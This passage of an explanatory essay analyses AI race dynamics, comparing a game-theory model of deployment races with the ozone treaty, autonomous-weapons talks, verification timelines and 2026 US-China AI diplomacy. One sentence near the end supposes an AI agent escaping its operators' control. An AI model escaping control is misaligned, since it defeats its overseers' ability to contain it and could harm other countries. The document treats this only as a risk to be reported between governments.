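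Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the winner takes everything. Each side will deploy once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader can expect to gain overall only if V exceeds 37.5. Between those values, both sides race although each expects a net loss. If a warning shot doubles their estimate of D, the threshold for an overall gain rises to 62.5 but the threshold for deploying stays at 12.5, so the race looks worse without slowing. The warning shot may even speed the race up if each side thinks its own system is safer, since each then has more reason to deploy first.

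Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In this example, if the leader stood to lose a deposit of 200 for deploying an unsafe system, both sides would wait until V reached 62.5, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, but suggests that smaller deposits would still help.

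The result depends on the assumption that each side will deploy even if its rival holds back. If holding back could mean that nobody deploys, D matters again. An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race starts.

Tan also treats a warning shot as news about how bad a disaster would be, but it might instead show that disaster is more likely. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the deployment threshold would double from 12.5 to 25, because the prize would be less likely. The race would slow somewhat, though both sides would still deploy at values where they expect to lose.

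*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about agreement between states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In this account, mutual restraint is so much better than a race that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. This resembles the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where racing and pacing are both stable. Whether Tan or the optimists are right depends mostly on how much the winner would get. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better fit AI companies that release comparable models every few months, while Tan's would fit a single system that gave its owner permanent dominance.

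Tan's account of monitoring also supports early agreements. While both sides are far from deploying, reliable monitoring lets them relax and concentrate on safety. But if monitoring later shows a lagging side that its rival is about to finish, that side may respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

### Ozone

Governments have sometimes started negotiating after a vague warning and finished after a sharper one. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed this ozone loss.

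| Date | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | |
| 1978 | | The United States bans most CFC spray cans, and Sweden announces a ban |
| 1979 | The US National Academy of Sciences predicts an eventual ozone loss of about 16% | |
| January 1982 | | Talks on a convention begin |
| 1984 | The Academy's estimate is down to 2–4% | |
| 22 March 1985 | | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention |
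| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica | |
| 16 September 1987 | | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| Late September 1987 | Aircraft measurements point strongly to chlorine as the cause of the hole | |
| 1 January 1989 | | The protocol enters into force |

The spray-can bans were an inexpensive early response because manufacturers had other propellants, but they made an international deal harder. Countries that had banned CFC spray cans wanted everybody else to do the same, while the European Community, whose producers had plenty of spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed the rule that would burden it least. The Vienna Convention therefore contained no limits on CFCs, only promises to cooperate on research and share information. An accompanying resolution asked governments to keep negotiating and to hold a conference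 on a protocol in 1987 if possible.

Scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole 55 days after countries signed the Vienna Convention, and the Montreal Protocol followed 28 months later. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

The convention's effect on that timing is hard to measure. If governments had started negotiating it only after May 1985 and had taken as long as they actually did, the protocol would have come about three years later. That is probably the longest the delay could have been, because the ozone hole would have made them hurry and they could have skipped the convention. There could also have been no delay, since the convention did not enter into force until 1988 and its legal machinery therefore can't have been essential in Montreal in 1987.

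The effect may have been real, because the resolution set the 1987 date and governments adopted it before anyone outside a small group of scientists knew about the hole. The delegates also already had a mandate and had spent several years learning one another's positions. It seems plausible that this saved about a year, but that is a guess.

The hole's influence is also disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately set it aside because nobody had established its cause. But so alarming a discovery probably had some effect on the politicians who instructed them. A reasonable reading is that the framework largely fixed the date and the hole helped make strict limits acceptable.

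The protocol also changed the incentives, as Tan recommends for AI. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a country could not gain by staying out and selling to members. American producers, already subject to the spray-can ban, had come to prefer international limits to further rules that applied only to them, and the largest expected to sell substitutes. In 1990 governments added a fund to help poorer countries comply. They also agreed to phase out CFCs altogether, and they could reach that agreement quickly because the protocol provided for regular scientific reviews.

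Other framework agreements have taken longer to produce effective limits. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, also started early. Diplomats first discussed them in Geneva in May 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, when few armies had any. A formal group of experts began work in 2017 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but there was still no treaty by the end of 2025.

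One reason is that the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations and only three, including Russia, voted against, but the resolution is not binding.

Countries also have less incentive to agree on autonomous weapons than they had on ozone. Every country stood to lose from a thinner ozone layer, and inspectors could compare tonnes of CFCs produced, imported and exported. An army that gives up autonomous weapons loses an advantage, and its rivals can't easily check whether a drone's software lets it attack on its own. The later discovery of the ozone hole showed everybody a danger, while armies learned from the war in Ukraine how useful it is for a drone to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. The early start gave diplomats a forum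 and a shared vocabulary, and it may yet help, but it did not give the main military powers a reason to agree.

AI resembles both cases. A catastrophe could harm everybody, as ozone loss would have, but better AI also gives companies and armies an advantage.

### How long verification takes

CFC negotiators could rely on trade and production statistics, but parties to an agreement to slow AI would need to know what happens inside one another's data centres. Times marked "est." are rough judgements.

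| Method | What it could show | Time before it works |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Whether a state is building very large data centres | Available now |
| Tests that both sides can run | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Months, if both sides get access (est.) |
| Inspectors at declared data centres | Whether a site is running a large training job | One to three years (est.) |
| Monitoring built into AI chips | How much computation a chip does, and for what | Several years, including replacing older chips (est.) |

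*The Manhattan Trap* relies partly on satellites to check compliance, because a project to build superintelligence would need data centres too big to hide. Satellites help much less with an agreement to pause than with an agreement not to build, since a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

Experts worked out how to verify a nuclear test ban well before governments agreed to one. In 1976 a UN disarmament body set up a group of seismologists to study how a worldwide network could detect underground nuclear tests. The group ran large trials in 1984 and 1991. Serious negotiations on a complete test ban began only in 1994 and produced a treaty in 1996, with a monitoring system that drew heavily on the group's work. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United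 States, have not.

The ozone schedule gives a rough idea of what such delays mean for AI. With the framework already in place, the protocol took 25 months from the opening of talks in December 1986 to its entry into force. Suppose again that danger begins when models can complete 20-hour hacking tasks, and that task length doubles every 4.7 months. Negotiators who needed 25 months would have to start when models could complete half-hour tasks. Counted from 1982, the ozone process took seven years. Negotiators who needed that long would have to start when models could complete only tasks of less than a second, which is no use as a trigger, so they couldn't wait for a warning sign at all.

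### A request for the means to slow down

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), it says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The 1,134 people who signed at launch included company heads and chief scientists, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300.

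The letter asks for what the worked example calls a hedge. It argues that no company or country can slow down alone, so the tools for slowing down together have to exist before anyone can choose to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not ask anyone to stop or pause.

Verification tools differ from the earlier hedges because they pay off only if rivals later agree to use them. Suppose they cost 4, like the earlier hedge, and would also be worth 11.7 after an early alarm if there were an agreement. They are then worth building if the chance of agreement is above about 34%. The tools might themselves raise that chance, since rivals cite the lack of verification as one reason for refusing.

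The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who doubts that full automation is close could still support building the option. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

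Company leaders' incentives divided them more than their words did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American labs and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. But Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. Even a sincere warning from a leading company invites distrust if the remedy would keep smaller competitors behind.

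### Washington and Beijing

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything, and anyone who holds it will find a vague warning a poor reason to slow down.

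Less than three weeks later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

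On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

An incident channel carries late, precise warnings, often after the harm has begun, although quick notice of an escaped AI agent could still help the other side protect itself. Sharing test methods is more useful for earlier warnings. If Chinese and American testers could run the same test on their own models and get similar results, neither would have to take the other's word for the danger. That would come close to meeting the ICML paper's condition for a credible warning. But the most informative tests for hacking or weapons also show a rival what to build.

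Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that the meeting came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced technology. The same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

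Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his statement and an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Negotiators at the UN have spent years on what human involvement means and how anybody would check it, and neither account contains an answer to those questions.

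By late November, the two governments had a forum and a promised channel for incidents, but no limits on AI development. The 1985 Vienna Convention provided more, because it came with an agreed date for negotiating limits. The two sides could still use the forum to build verification tools, as IFP proposes. But the forum depends on a wider relationship that could deteriorate quickly. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
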